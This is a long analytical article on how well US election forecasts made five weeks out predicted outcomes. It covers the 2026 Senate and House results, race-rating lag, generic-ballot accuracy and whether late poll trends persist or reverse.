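Democrats' chance of control rose from 71% on October 3 to 74.6% on October 16 and 82% at the end in Silver's forecast, and from 72% to 79% in FiftyPlusOne's. A forecast should rise when a modest lead holds and less time remains for it to disappear. Democrats also gained ground in the polls in eight of the 12 closest races during the last two weeks, by Morris and Marriner's count. The forecasters never fully agreed, though. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) lists final market prices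 of about 76% for a Democratic Senate, while The Economist called the chamber a coin flip.

Readers needed to know the raters' past records to interpret their labels. In Cook's House ratings for the midterms from 2010 to 2022, the president's party won only about 40% of toss-ups. Morris and Marriner estimated that the final Senate labels implied a 62% chance of a Democratic majority if a toss-up meant a 50% chance of winning and a lean meant 75%. Using each rater's past record in midterms raised the figure to 76%. Some raters also changed their ratings very late. Commander (2026), in *Forecaster shifts 9 Senate races as Nate Silver touts Democratic polls*, reported that Inside Elections shifted nine Senate races on October 29, five days before the election, all towards Democrats. Ohio and Texas had been toss-ups until that day.

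### The nine gains, seat by seat

Democrats gained nine Senate seats, their largest midterm gain since 1958, according to AP's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026). Trump had won eight of the nine states in 2024, seven of them by at least 10 points.

For each gain, the table gives a polling average from before the five-week mark and a probability from after it. The polling averages are RealClearPolitics figures for September 16, 48 days before the election, from Fitzgerald (2026), in *RealClear*. The probabilities are Silver's for October 16, 18 days before the election.

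| State | Polling average, September 16 | Democrat's chance, October 16 | Final Democratic margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | | 96% | 19.6 |
| Texas | Democrat +2.6 | 71% | 12.1 |
| Maine | Democrat +2.5 | 72% | 5.7 |
| Kansas | | 51% | 5.4 |
| Ohio | Democrat +3.2 | 74% | 5.3 |
| South Carolina | | Under 50% | 4.5 |
| Alaska | Democrat +2.0 | 63% | 4.4 |
| Iowa | Republican +0.5 | 58% | 4.2 |
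| Mississippi | | | 0.8 |

**North Carolina** was the only one of the nine that looked nearly settled in early October. The Senate Leadership Fund, which spends heavily for Republican candidates, scaled back there around the start of the month. Roy Cooper, a former governor, led by 9.9 points on October 24 in the RealClearPolitics average, as reported in Newsmax's *RealClear Poll* (2026), and won by almost twice that margin.

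Democrats led by 2 to 3 points in Ohio, Maine, Texas and Alaska in mid-September 2026. By September 23, Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) showed Democrats ahead in four key Senate battlegrounds, although Republicans had far more money. Leads of this size fail fairly often, but all four held.

Texas was by far the largest surprise among them. James Talarico's polling lead over Ken Paxton barely changed over the seven weeks before the election. It was 2.6 points on September 16, 1.5 on October 24 and 2.6 in the final average, and he won by 12.1. Stevenson (2026), in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*, ranked the 9.5-point error as the largest in the races he compared. In August, Silver's model had rated Texas the state most likely to decide control of the Senate, but Talarico's margin there was more than twice the margin in the state that did decide it.

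In Maine, Susan Collins lost to Troy Jackson by 5.7 points after trailing him in the polls by 2.5 in mid-September and 1.4 in late October. She had trailed in the polls in 2020 and won, which gave people a reason to discount the later polls.

**Iowa and Kansas** stayed close to even. In mid-September the Republican in Iowa, Ashley Hinson, led Josh Turek by 44.2% to 43.8%, with 12% of respondents naming neither. On October 24 Republicans were still narrowly ahead in both states. Iowa's final polling average was a tie. Democrats won both seats by 4 to 5 points, including their first Senate win in Kansas since 1932.

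**South Carolina** became competitive just as the five-week mark passed. On September 30, Cillizza (2026) wrote in *The 10 Senate Seats Most Likely to Flip* that credible polls showed a real race between the appointed Republican senator, Darline Graham, and Annie Andrews. Graham was still the narrow favourite in Silver's October 16 forecast and led by 2.6 points in the final average, but Andrews won by 4.5 points.

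**Mississippi** was the gain that forecasters came closest to missing entirely. Cillizza noted at the end of September that people were starting to reconsider the race, but every major rater still had it as likely or safe Republican on election eve. Stanton and Bickerton (2026), in *Midterms map shows Senate before and after*, reported the morning after the election that Scott Colom had 48.95% of the count and the Republican senator Cindy Hyde-Smith had 48.94%. Colom won by 0.8 points.

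Democrats also held every seat they were defending. Michigan and New Hampshire had looked close in mid-September, with Democratic leads of 1.8 and 4 points, and Democrats won them by 7.1 and 13.7. The New Hampshire lead was weakly supported. It came from three polls. One had the Republican ahead and one was a tie, so the third must have had the Democrat, Chris Pappas, ahead by more than 12 points.

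### Did the published ranges include 56 seats?

FiftyPlusOne's August forecast gave a range of 47 to 55 seats, and the result was one seat above it. If the range kept the same width around the September median of 52, it would have run from 48 to 56, with the result at its upper limit. Three days before the election, the forecasting site Call the Map, in *Senate forecast* (2026), gave an 80% range of 46 to 56, which just included the result. An 80% range is designed so that about one result in ten falls above it. Inside Elections' late September projection was much narrower, and Democrats finished five seats above its top.

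FiftyPlusOne's September median of 52 Democratic seats was four too low, which makes the error in votes sound larger than it was. Democrats won four of their nine gains, in Mississippi, Iowa, Alaska and South Carolina, by 4.5 points or less. If every Senate race had been slightly more than 4.5 points better for Republicans, Democrats would have lost those four and finished with 52 seats. With a shift of about 5.4 points, they would also have lost Ohio and Kansas and finished with 50 seats, and Republicans would have kept control.

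Democrats could also easily have won more seats. Republicans held Louisiana by 1.8 points and Florida by 2.9, so a further shift of 3 points would have given Democrats 58 seats. With so many close races, a modest national error could put a forecast off by several seats in either direction. A forecaster who gave Democrats a 71% chance of control five weeks earlier was therefore not too cautious, even though the final majority looks large.

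### Did the leaders win?

Most candidates who were ahead won in 2026. In Fitzgerald's mid-September averages, the leader went on to win in six of seven races. The exception was Hinson, who led by half a point in Iowa. Whaley's account of Silver's October forecast names the favourites in 12 races, and 11 of them won. The exception was Graham in South Carolina. Neither list includes Mississippi.

This record makes the polls look better than they were. The seven September averages missed the final margin by 5.3 points on average, and all seven understated the Democrat. Morris attributes most of the understatement in the final polls to pollsters' assumptions about turnout. Democrats had small leads in six of the seven races and won them by more than the polls showed. If the polls had overstated the Democrats by the same amounts instead, five of those six would have lost, and only Sherrod Brown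 in Ohio would still have won.

Several candidates who led five weeks out in earlier elections lost. In 2016 Russ Feingold lost Wisconsin by 3.4 points and Evan Bayh lost Indiana by 9.7. In 2020 Cal Cunningham lost North Carolina by 1.8 points, and Gideon lost Maine. In 2024 Bob Casey lost Pennsylvania by 0.2 points and Brown lost Ohio by 3.6, after both had led in September.

A shortage of polls explains only some of these failures. Indiana in 2016 and North Dakota in 2012 had few polls. In North Dakota, the Republican Rick Berg led in most of the independent polls but lost by about a point. But North Carolina in 2020 and Pennsylvania in 2024 had plenty of polls. The Texas average of September 2026 included ten polls, and its error was nearly as large as that of the three-poll New Hampshire average.

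A large share of undecided voters looks like a better warning sign of a miss, at least in 2026. In mid-September the share of respondents who named neither main candidate was 13% in New Hampshire, 12% in Iowa, 9% in Michigan and 7% in Texas. These states had the four largest errors, from 4.7 to 9.7 points. In Maine, Ohio and Alaska, where fewer voters were uncommitted, the averages missed by 2 to 3 points. Seven races are too few to prove a rule, but the pattern fits what happened in Maine in 2020. The size of the undecided group doesn't show which candidate will benefit from a miss.

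A state's partisan lean is harder to use. Orman, Bayh and Brown led in states that leaned against them and then lost, which suggests that undecided voters tend to return to their usual party. But Gideon lost in a state that leaned towards her. In September 2026, Talarico, Brown and Mary Peltola of Alaska led in Republican states, and all three went on to win by larger margins.

The clearest pattern among the leaders who lost is that those in the same year tend to belong to the same party. The prominent ones were Democrats in 2014, 2016, 2020 and 2024, and Republicans in 2026. By Morris's count, September averages had overstated Democrats in all 24 races for senator, governor and president in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan since 2016, by about 6 points on average. Subtracting 6 points from the Democratic margins of September 2026 would have predicted Republican wins in all three states' Senate races,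 but Democrats won all three. In Ohio, Brown led by a few points in September of both 2024 and 2026, then lost the first election and won the second.

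## How have House forecasts made five weeks out turned out?

Five weeks before an election, forecasters have usually picked which party would win the House, but they have been much less reliable on the number of seats. In 2026 they correctly expected a Democratic majority, but Democrats won at least 260 seats, while the top of the Cook Political Report's late-September range was 230.

### Forecasting districts that nobody polls

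Most House districts never get a public poll, so forecasters combine the generic ballot, the district's past vote and race ratings to estimate what one would show.

House forecasts start with the national environment and add the district's partisan lean. FiftyPlusOne calculates that lean from the last two presidential elections, giving the more recent one 80% of the weight. If the country favours Democrats by 8 points and a district leans Republican by 6, the Democrat starts 2 points ahead. A Republican incumbent whose personal popularity is worth 3 points would turn that into a 1-point Republican lead.

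Polls of other districts help refine the estimate. If Democrats are beating this simple calculation in the rural districts that have polls, they are probably beating it in similar districts that don't. Silver Bulletin applies this idea by scoring how similar every state and district is to every other in politics, demography and geography. The results are still rough, and FiftyPlusOne adds a range of error of about 9 points on the margin for House seats without polls.

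Race ratings usually make up about 10% of FiftyPlusOne's House forecast by Election Day, compared with about 50% for polls and 40% for fundamentals.

Errors about single districts partly cancel out over 435 seats, but an error in estimating the national environment shifts every district's forecast in the same direction. Forecasters must also decide how to weigh national and local polls when they disagree. If the generic ballot has Democrats ahead by 8 points but polls of individual races suggest a national lead of 4, Silver Bulletin estimates a lead of about 6. Nathan Gonzales of Inside Elections described a gap of this kind in Roll Call in late September 2026. Democrats won that year by more than the generic ballot suggested, so giving any weight to the race polls made the estimate less accurate.

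### How well the generic ballot predicts the national vote

The final generic-ballot polls before midterms have been accurate, with an average error of 1.1 points since 1954 (Pew Research Center, 2002). Wike (2006), in *Are National Polls Reliable Predictors of Midterm Elections?*, reported the same figure for Gallup's final polls. It appears to refer to a party's share of the vote, which would make the error on the margin about 2 points. Wike also noted that the generic-ballot question works less well in presidential years. In those years, pollsters usually ask about the presidential race first, which may influence the answer about the House.

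Generic-ballot polls are less accurate five weeks out than in the final week. Quantus' *When Do Midterm Polls Start to Tell the Truth?* compares the polling average with the result in three midterms, including 2022. The average missed the margin by about 3.7 points around October 1, 2.3 points by October 15 and 1.9 points in the final week, so about half of the early-October error remained.

Three elections are a very small sample, and individual years differ a lot. RealClearPolling's *GOP’s Generic Ballot Blues* (2026) reports that Democrats led by 8.0 points in February 2018, stayed near that level all year and won by 8.4. In 2022, according to Quantus, they led by about 2 points in early August and were close to even around October 1. They then lost the national vote by about 2.8 points.

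At one point in the 2022 campaign, National Review calculated that Republicans led by 2.8 points in polls of likely voters but trailed by 2.8 in polls of registered voters. The likely-voter polls turned out to be right. Likely-voter polls were also closer to the result in 2026, when they showed a larger Democratic lead than registered-voter polls did, but they still greatly underestimated the Democrats' margin.

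Even the final polls before an election can miss by several points. Mother Jones' *The Generic Congressional Ballot* (2012) found that Republicans beat the final week's average by 2.6 to 3.6 points in 2002, 2004 and 2006, but fell short of it in 2008 and 2010. According to a FAIR newsletter, the RealClearPolitics average had Democrats ahead by 6.8 points in 2020, but they won by 3.1.

The miss in 2026 was larger than any of these. On September 18, *The race raters are lowballing the Democrats* (Morris, 2026) had Democrats ahead by 7 points among likely voters, and by early October Silver's average had them ahead by about 9. With nearly all votes counted on December 2, they led by 14.2 points (Political Wire, *Democrats’ National Lead Keeps Growing*, 2026). *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (Montanaro and Conley, 2026) put the vote at 56% to 42%. The early-October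 average therefore understated the Democrats' lead by about 5 points, as did the final polls.

### How votes become seats

A forecaster who knows the national vote still has to convert it into seats. Three political scientists, Joseph Bafumi, Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien, have forecast midterms since 2006 with a method that keeps the two steps apart. They described it for the Center for Politics before the 2018 election:

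1. They estimate the national vote from generic-ballot polls taken four to five months before the election and from which party holds the presidency. The out-party has usually gained ground from that point, so they expect it to do so again.
2. They use the previous House election to work out how a district's vote depends on its earlier votes for the House and for president. Open seats and seats with an incumbent get separate equations.
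3. They simulate 3,000 elections. In each one they draw a national vote at random from the likely range, predict every district with some random error, and count the seats.

Bafumi, Erikson and Wlezien predicted the vote to within about a point in the 2010 and 2018 wave elections, but gave the winning party 13 or 14 seats too few. In *Postmortems of the 2010 Midterm Election Forecasts* (2011), they recalled predicting in July 2010 that Republicans would take 52.9% of the vote, which was nearly right. They had expected 229 Republican seats, and the party won 242. In 2018 they predicted that Democrats would take 53.6% of the two-party vote and 221 seats. Democrats took about 54.0% (Bendekgey, 2018, *Consistency of Forecasts for the U.S. House of Representatives*) and won 235 seats.

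One reason is that a district's last result can be a poor guide to what a party could achieve there. Parties put little effort into seats they expect to lose. When the national mood turns in their favour, they find better candidates and spend money in places where they had barely competed. A forecaster who assumes a uniform swing, with every district moving by the same amount, misses this. Even knowing the national vote exactly, that forecaster would have predicted only about half of the Democratic gains in 2006 and about 15 too few Republican gains in 2010. Bafumi and colleagues warned of this in 2018 and suggested treating their own forecast as a lower bound for Democrats.

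Bendekgey, who rebuilt four academic House models, offers another explanation for 2018. Some groups of voters probably swung to Democrats by more than average, and they happened to live in districts that Democrats could win. In the Bafumi model, a party also automatically loses any district it left uncontested at the previous election, but Democrats won Texas's 32nd district in 2018 after fielding no candidate there in 2016.

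How votes translate into seats also depends on the district map. Democrats won the national House vote by about 1 point in 2012 but took only 201 seats. In 2022 they lost it by about 3 points but took 213. The difference is largely due to the new districts states drew in between, so forecasters can't reuse an earlier decade's ratio of votes to seats without adjusting it.

Democrats gained 45 House seats in 2026, when the House vote swung almost 17 points toward them from 2024, a year Republicans had won it by about 2.6 points. The map had given reason to expect limited gains. In 2024, 90% of winning Republicans had won by 10 points or more, and Brookings estimated that Democrats would need a swing well above 10 points to match their 2018 gains. The new maps had also made the median district about 2 points more Republican, according to Brookings' *Democrats on track to outperform 2026 House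 forecasts* (2026). But the Democratic vote gain was much larger than forecasters had expected, so the way they converted votes into seats probably doesn't explain most of the 2026 miss.

### The record since 2006

**In 2010** forecasters expected Republicans to gain many seats, and they gained even more. In mid-September Silver gave Republicans a two-in-three chance of winning the House and expected them to gain 45 seats, according to *Comparison of forecasts for the 2010 congressional elections* (2010). On October 2, *Daily Update* (2010), a post on a blog that turned market prices into seat estimates, estimated that they would win 227 seats and had a 73% chance of control. Of five forecasts that teams of political scientists published together that October, two still favoured Democrats. Republicans won 242 seats.

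Forecasts for the next midterm were much more accurate. A week before the 2014 election, *National polls and district information point to a 10 seat GOP midterm* (Bafumi, Erikson and Wlezien, 2014) predicted that Republicans would win 244 seats, and they won 247. Bendekgey reports that four of that year's five academic forecasts were within four seats of the result, though one team admitted it had been somewhat lucky.

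Academic forecasters did worse in 2016, when they all erred in the Democrats' favour. Bendekgey writes that the Democratic gains they predicted never materialized, although Democrats did pick up six seats. In October 2018, four academic models implied Democratic gains of 27, 30, 44 and 44 seats, an average of 36. Democrats gained 41 seats.

In 2020 forecasters got even the direction of the change in seats wrong. Gonzales expected Republicans to lose House seats, and recalls that most Republicans expected the same. Democrats kept their majority but fell from 235 seats to 222. In 2022 Republicans won the House as expected, but gained only nine seats. In *The House*, Kondik (2026) counts both 2020 and 2022 as years when a party fell short of what Sabato's Crystal Ball had expected.

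The site Race to the WH came within one seat of each party's total in 2022, according to its page *How the House Forecast Works*. But in 2024 it overrated the Democrats' chances of winning a majority.

The table compares the available forecasts with the results. Some forecasts were made well before or after the five-week mark, and for 2016, 2020 and 2022 the table gives only the direction of the forecast. Seat changes are counted from the previous general election.

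| Election | Forecast | Democratic seats forecast | Democratic seats won (change) | National House vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Bafumi–Erikson–Wlezien model | Within 2 of the result | 233 (+31) | Democrats by 8 |
| 2008 | | | 257 (+24) | Democrats by 11 |
| 2010 | Market prices, October 2 | 208 | 193 (−64) | Republicans by 7 |
| 2012 | | | 201 (+8) | Democrats by 1 |
| 2014 | Bafumi–Erikson–Wlezien model, October 27 | 191 | 188 (−13) | Republicans by 6 |
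| 2016 | Academic models | More than 194 | 194 (+6) | Republicans by 1 |
| 2018 | Four academic models, October | 221 to 238 | 235 (+41) | Democrats by 8 |
| 2020 | Inside Elections | More than 235 | 222 (−13) | Democrats by 3 |
| 2022 | Crystal Ball | Fewer than 213 | 213 (−9) | Republicans by 3 |
| 2024 | | | 215 (+2) | Republicans by 3 |
| 2026 | FiftyPlusOne, September 18 | 238 | 260 (+45) | Democrats by 14 |
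| 2026 | Cook, September 25 | 220 to 230 | 260 (+45) | Democrats by 14 |
| 2026 | Inside Elections, September 29 | 217 to 225 | 260 (+45) | Democrats by 14 |

The 2026 total could still rise, because two races remained uncalled as of December 4 (Lee, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*, 2026). Both are in Louisiana and go to runoffs in December (ABC News, *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 259 seats*, 2026).

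House seats change hands far more in midterms than in presidential years. A forecast of no change would have missed by an average of 34 seats in the six midterms and 11 in the five presidential elections. By that benchmark, the October 2010 estimate was good even though it was 15 seats off, because it predicted about three quarters of the Republican gain. The middle of Cook's range in September 2026 predicted less than a quarter of the Democratic gain. In 2020, a forecast of no change would have been more accurate than any forecast of Democratic gains.

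### Why race ratings lag in midterms

Raters judge one contest at a time and give less weight to national conditions such as the president's approval. Much of their local evidence is slow to reflect a change in the national mood. Raters could compensate by assuming that the president's party will lose ground, as it almost always does in midterms. But Silver has found that they tend to assume a neutral year until late in the campaign.

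When the national polls move, raters often wait for polls of individual races to confirm the change, as Gonzales did in September 2026. They may then change many ratings at once. Cook shifted 15 House races towards Democrats on September 25, and the Crystal Ball changed 28 ratings on October 20. Kondik said the October changes were based more on the overall trend than on news from particular districts.

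This delay showed in the summer of 2026, when the ratings hardly moved in two months while Democrats' lead on the generic ballot grew. In July, Democrats led by about 5 points, and *Democrats are still likely to flip the House, but it's close* calculated that splitting the toss-ups evenly would give them 217 seats. By September 18, they led by 7 points among likely voters. That day, Morris read the labels of the three main raters literally, taking a toss-up as a 50% chance and a lean as about 70%, and got an average of 218 seats.

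FiftyPlusOne measured the lag over the last five midterms. In seats that raters still called toss-ups 180 days before the election, the out-party's average winning margin was about 5 points. Seats that Cook rated as leaning against the out-party at that stage finished almost tied.

The lag is smaller by early autumn but still matters. Morris took Cook's House ratings from 45 days before the 2010, 2014, 2018 and 2022 midterms and counted how often the out-party won.

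| Cook's rating 45 days before the election | Number of seats | Won by the out-party |
|---|---|---|
| Safe for the president's party | 311 | 0% |
| Likely for the president's party | 69 | 12% |
| Leaning to the president's party | 86 | 22% |
| Toss-up | 131 | 67% |
| Leaning to the out-party | 37 | 95% |
| Likely for the out-party | 73 | 100% |
| Safe for the out-party | 395 | 100% |

The out-party also won 67% of the toss-ups at Inside Elections and the Crystal Ball. Out-party candidates almost always won the races rated as leaning their way, while candidates from the president's party lost about one in five of theirs.

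Democrats did especially well in 2018, winning 23 of the 28 Republican-held seats that Cook called toss-ups 45 days out. Without those seats, the out-party's share of toss-ups would still be about 63%. In Cook's final ratings for the same four midterms, the out-party won about 60% of toss-ups. The out-party's true share of toss-ups at five weeks has therefore probably been around 65%.

If results in toss-up seats typically vary by about 7 points around their average, the average result would have to be about 3 points in the out-party's favour for it to win two thirds of them. By this rough estimate, a little over half of the 5-point lag seen at 180 days remains 45 days before the election.

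But applying this correction every year would be a mistake. In 2022 Republicans were the out-party and did worse than the Crystal Ball forecast, so shifting the forecast further towards them would have increased the error. Rating-based models have also overshot. In 2018 the political scientist James Campbell predicted the change in seats from the number that Cook considered in trouble. He had narrowed his definition of "in trouble" after a poor forecast in 2016, and he forecast a Democratic gain of 44 seats. Bendekgey calculated that the original definition would have implied a gain of 68. The ratings were useful in 2018, but forecasters had only a few elections to learn how to interpret them from.

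### The forecasts for 2026

The raters had been cautious all year. In June, The Argument noted that Cook and the Crystal Ball both rated more seats as leaning Republican than Democratic, while its own model gave Democrats an 86% chance of winning the House.

By September 18, Cook rated 206 seats as at least leaning Democratic, 208 as at least leaning Republican and 21 as toss-ups. Morris corrected the three raters' labels for their past record, which raised the expected number of Democratic seats from 218 to 228 and the chance of a Democratic majority to 83%. FiftyPlusOne's full model, which also used polls and fundamentals, had a median of 238 Democratic seats and a 98% chance of a Democratic majority.

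A week later, Cook projected that Democrats would gain 5 to 15 seats, as Santaliz (2026) reported in *House Republicans on track to lose majority*. Cook's ratings at the time favoured Democrats in 208 seats and Republicans in 205, with 22 toss-ups. To reach 230 seats, the top of Cook's range, Democrats would have had to win every toss-up and every seat where they were favoured.

To reach 260, Democrats must also have won at least 30 of the 205 seats that Cook rated as leaning Republican or safer. That was very unusual, since by Morris's percentages the out-party won only about 27 comparable seats in the four earlier midterms combined. Forecasters could have expected from past midterms that Democrats would win most of the toss-ups, but they had little reason to expect so many wins in seats that favored Republicans.

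Inside Elections was more cautious still. On September 29 it projected that Democrats would gain two to 10 seats, and a gain of two would have left them one seat short of a majority. Many of the seats in play were in places where Democrats had not won for years or even decades, and Gonzales knew that polls had underestimated Republicans before. He nevertheless considered Democrats on course to win the House, and he raised the possibility that pollsters had overcorrected and were now underestimating Democratic support.

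On September 8, the Brookings commentary predicted a Democratic gain of 25 to 30 seats, compared with a consensus of about 17. It argued that the president's unpopularity and the midterm pattern would outweigh local factors. It said the out-party had gained 31 to 63 seats in earlier midterms this century when it had a similar late-summer lead, but predicted a smaller gain this time because fewer districts were competitive. Its forecast implied 240 to 245 Democratic seats, which was at least 15 too low. It was still closer than the forecasts from FiftyPlusOne and the raters, even though it was made eight weeks before the election.

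The raters raised their projections in October. By October 19 Cook expected a Democratic gain of 10 to 20 seats, according to News From The States' *With 2 weeks until midterms, analysts say Dems still on track* (2026). The next day Kondik rated 223 seats as at least leaning Democratic, 200 as at least leaning Republican and 12 as toss-ups. He thought Democrats would get close to the 235 seats they had won in 2018 and could win more. These changes brought the raters closer to the result, but two weeks before the election they were still about 25 seats or more below it.

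### Right about control, wrong about size

On October 3, according to Political Wire, Silver gave Democrats a 93% chance of winning the House, FiftyPlusOne 99% and Decision Desk HQ 75%. All three were right about control. A forecast can be right about control even if it gets the number of seats badly wrong, as long as the error favours the expected winner or is too small to erase the expected majority.

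The middle of Cook's range was 225 seats, 35 below the result. A week earlier, FiftyPlusOne's model had a median of 238, which is a fair estimate of what national polls and fundamentals implied at the time. By that measure, about 13 of the 35 seats came from the raters' caution in following the national polls. The model also missed the other 22, mainly because Democrats won the national vote by much more than the polls suggested.

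FiftyPlusOne's forecast was right about control partly because it underestimated Democrats rather than overestimating them. Its median was 238 Democratic seats, 20 above the 218 needed for a majority, and Democrats won 260. An equal miss in the other direction would have left them with 216 seats and Republicans in control. In mid-September Democrats led the national polls by 7 points, about 7 fewer than their final margin. If the polls had instead overestimated them by that much, the national vote would have been roughly tied, and Democrats could easily have fallen short of a majority because the maps had become more Republican since 2024.

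## Do late-September trends continue or reverse by Election Day?

A party that gains in the polls during September isn't especially likely to gain again in October. When a good polling average shifts, much of the change lasts, whereas sharp swings in single polls usually fade. In midterms, the party that doesn't hold the presidency tends to gain as the election approaches, but only about half a point of that gain comes after late September.

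Democrats had been gaining for weeks by September 29, 2026. Jonathan Bernstein said that day, in remarks Goddard quoted, that the trend might continue all through October, or that Republicans might simply have had a bad few weeks, in which case opinion would move partway back towards a more normal balance.

Bernstein was describing momentum and reversion. The remaining possibility is a random walk, in which past movement doesn't help predict future movement. In the table, *k* is a number between 0 and 1, and the example assumes a party's lead has just grown from 7 points to 9.

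| Hypothesis | Expected change next month | Expected lead next month if *k* is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | *k* × last month's change | 10 |
| Reversion | −*k* × last month's change | 8 |
| Random walk | 0 | 9 |

Under all three hypotheses, the actual change also includes movement that nobody can predict. So opinion still moves under a random walk, but the lead is as likely to grow as to shrink, which makes today's lead the best guess for next month's.

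### Does one gain lead to another?

The Democratic Strategist's *Not-So-Big Mo'* (2010) recounts a test for momentum that Nate Silver ran in October 2010. He took the polls of every Senate general election since 1998, compared the change in one period with the change in the next, and found no clear relationship. A candidate who had cut a 10-point deficit to 5 was no more likely than other candidates to gain in the next period.

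The economist Justin Wolfers argued in Brookings' *Detecting Political Momentum Is Harder Than You Think* (2010) that the test was unfair because random polling error could hide real momentum. Suppose a candidate's true lead is 5 points from August to October, and polls show 5 in August, 8 in September and 5 in October. The September reading is too high by chance, but it is used in both comparisons, so the test records a gain of 3 followed by a loss of 3. If opinion never moved and every reading had a random error of the same typical size, the correlation between successive changes would be −0.5.

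Wolfers proposed comparing periods that share no polls, for example the change from July to August with the change from September to October. He didn't have Silver's data, so he used unemployment figures to demonstrate the problem. He also offered to bet a dinner that the polls would show momentum once Silver ran the test properly.

Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien have better evidence on presidential elections. In Good Authority's *How to read the election polls — and keep your sanity* (2016), they averaged all the presidential polls from 1952 to 2008 by month and found a correlation of exactly zero between each month's change and the previous month's. Successive changes share a middle month, so Wolfers's objection applies here too, and they could have missed a slight tendency towards momentum. But a monthly average contains much less noise than a single poll, so strong momentum would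 probably have been visible.

In *A Bit More on Momentum* (Plain Blog About Politics, 2012), Bernstein explained why momentum should be rare. For one gain to cause another, some voters must react late to the original event or react to the gain itself. Primaries have far more of these voters than two-party general elections do, because many primary voters like several candidates and may switch to whoever has just won somewhere. A reply under Bernstein's post pointed out that Mitt Romney, who rose after the first presidential debate of 2012, had drawn level in the HuffPollster trend line by October 5, and that the race had stayed almost even for the three weeks since. Many commentators had seen his rise as momentum.

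Silver allowed for exceptions in individual races. A candidate who saves money for the end of the campaign may gain late, and an unknown candidate who gains from a first television advertisement may gain again from a second. A tightening race can also attract money from national party committees, which may tighten it further. These cases weren't common enough to show up in his data, but they give forecasters a reason to look at how much money a candidate has left, which is better evidence of a future gain than a recent gain is.

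### Swings that come from who answers

Swings in single polls tend to reverse, mostly because they are noise. In March 2016, a Reuters/Ipsos tracking poll had Hillary Clinton ahead of Donald Trump by 15 points on the 9th, ahead by 4 on the 13th, behind by 2 on the 20th and ahead by 15 again on the 29th. Andrew Gelman used these figures in Good Authority's *Every latest shift in the polls is news. But it shouldn’t be* (2016) to argue that an unusual poll is weak evidence of a change in opinion, and that the next poll will probably be closer to the average.

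Readers could have made the same mistake five weeks before the 2026 election. On September 29, *Democrats Open Huge Lead on Generic Ballot* (Goddard, 2026) reported a 15-point Democratic lead in an Economist/YouGov poll of likely voters. The next day, *Democrats Up on the Generic Ballot* (Goddard, 2026) reported a 6-point lead in a poll of registered voters by The Argument and Verasight. Political Wire's *Democrats Lead Republicans on Generic Ballot* (2026) then reported a 10-point lead in a CBS News/YouGov poll. The polls interviewed different people and defined the electorate differently, so the changing figures didn't mean that the Democratic lead had collapsed overnight and then recovered. The share of respondents who chose neither party also differed, from 9% in the Economist poll to none in The Argument's.

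Averaging removes most of this noise, but not swings caused by changes in who answers polls. When a candidate has a bad week, their supporters may become less willing to talk to pollsters. The candidate's support then falls in most polls at once, even if few voters have changed their minds.

Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014), in *The Mythical Swing Voter*, measured this effect around the debate of October 3, 2012, 34 days before the election. They ran a poll on the Xbox gaming platform for the last 45 days of the campaign, and many people answered it repeatedly. They analyzed the 83,283 people who had first answered before the debate. Each person had stated a party affiliation in that first interview, so the debate couldn't have influenced that answer.

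Barack Obama's estimated support fell by six points in the four days after the debate when the sample was adjusted only for demographic traits such as age, sex and education. It fell by only two to three points when the sample was also adjusted for party. Obama's margin therefore appeared to swing by about 12 points, while the real swing was about 4 to 6. The estimates differed because Democrats were much less likely than Republicans to take the poll for two weeks after the debate.

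Xbox users are not typical voters, but the estimates adjusted only for demographics moved much like ordinary telephone polls, and Rothschild and colleagues report finding the same pattern of response in standard polls. Some of the movement was also real. Most of the supporters Romney gained had been undecided, and relatively few had switched from Obama.

If a swing in the polls happens because one side's discouraged supporters stop answering them, it should disappear once those supporters start answering again. Such a swing would probably be gone by Election Day if it began in late September, but one that began in late October could still distort the final polls.

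Differences in response between Republican and Democratic voters cause swings in the polls only when those differences change. An imbalance that stays about the same makes every poll wrong by a similar amount. Such an imbalance can be large. *Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data* (Metrick and Wang, 2026) reports that Republican voters appeared in the 2020 sample of the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey, at only about 0.6 times the odds of Democratic voters. Before correction, the survey's estimates understated the Republican share by 16 to 18 points on average in both 2020 and 2024.

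The Republicans' apparent gain in the summer of 2026 was probably mostly noise. *GOP Gains Ground in Generic Ballot, but Democrats Still Far Ahead* (Draeger, 2026) reported that the Democrats' lead in the RealClearPolling average fell from 8.1 points on May 28 to 4.8 on June 22. At that pace, Republicans would have taken the lead by the end of July. But the next day, Strength In Numbers' *Beware phantom poll swings (and how to spot them)* (2026) attributed most of the fall to noise, particularly from pollsters with less robust methods. By July 30, Silver Bulletin (2026) showed the lead back up to 6.4 points, after a week in which five polls had put it between 7 and 11.

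### Reversion towards a predictable vote

Polls may also revert because voters themselves return to a predictable choice. Gelman and King (1993), in *Why Are American Presidential Election Campaign Polls so Variable*, asked why polls swung widely during the campaign when political scientists could predict the national vote for president to within a few points months in advance. In 1988, Michael Dukakis led by 17 points at one stage and lost by 8 (Gelman and King, *Party Competition and Media Messages in U.S. Presidential Elections*).

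Gelman and King examined more than 67,000 answers from 49 polls of that campaign and concluded that voters who answer early often haven't yet worked out which candidate suits them. During the campaign they learn where the candidates stand, and most end up with the choice that could have been predicted from their party loyalty and ideology. Gelman and King call these choices "enlightened preferences". They acknowledged that they could show this explanation fitted the evidence but couldn't prove it.

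Kaplan, Park and Gelman (2011), in *Understanding persuasion and activation in presidential campaigns*, found that people's votes became easier to predict from traits such as party, ideology, race, income and religiosity as Election Day approached in 2000, 2004 and 2008. They divided large surveys from each campaign into snapshots of about 600 people and measured how much better predictions based on these traits were than a guess that ignored them. On their scale, the improvement rose from about 0.65 to 0.74 during the 2000 campaign, from 0.75 to 0.88 in 2004 and from 0.60 to 0.80 in 2008.

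This version of reversion needs a different equation, because the expected change depends on where the polls stand and not on how they last moved:

expected change = *k* × (predictable result − current lead)

If a party gains in September but is still short of the result that fundamentals imply, the equation predicts a further gain. It predicts a loss only if the party has gone past that result. Dukakis was far past it in the summer of 1988, but he had already lost his lead by September, so his case provides little evidence about trends five weeks before an election. Kaplan and colleagues also claim support for reversion only over months. The individual voters they studied could all have become more predictable without any change in the national lead, if similar numbers had returned to each party.

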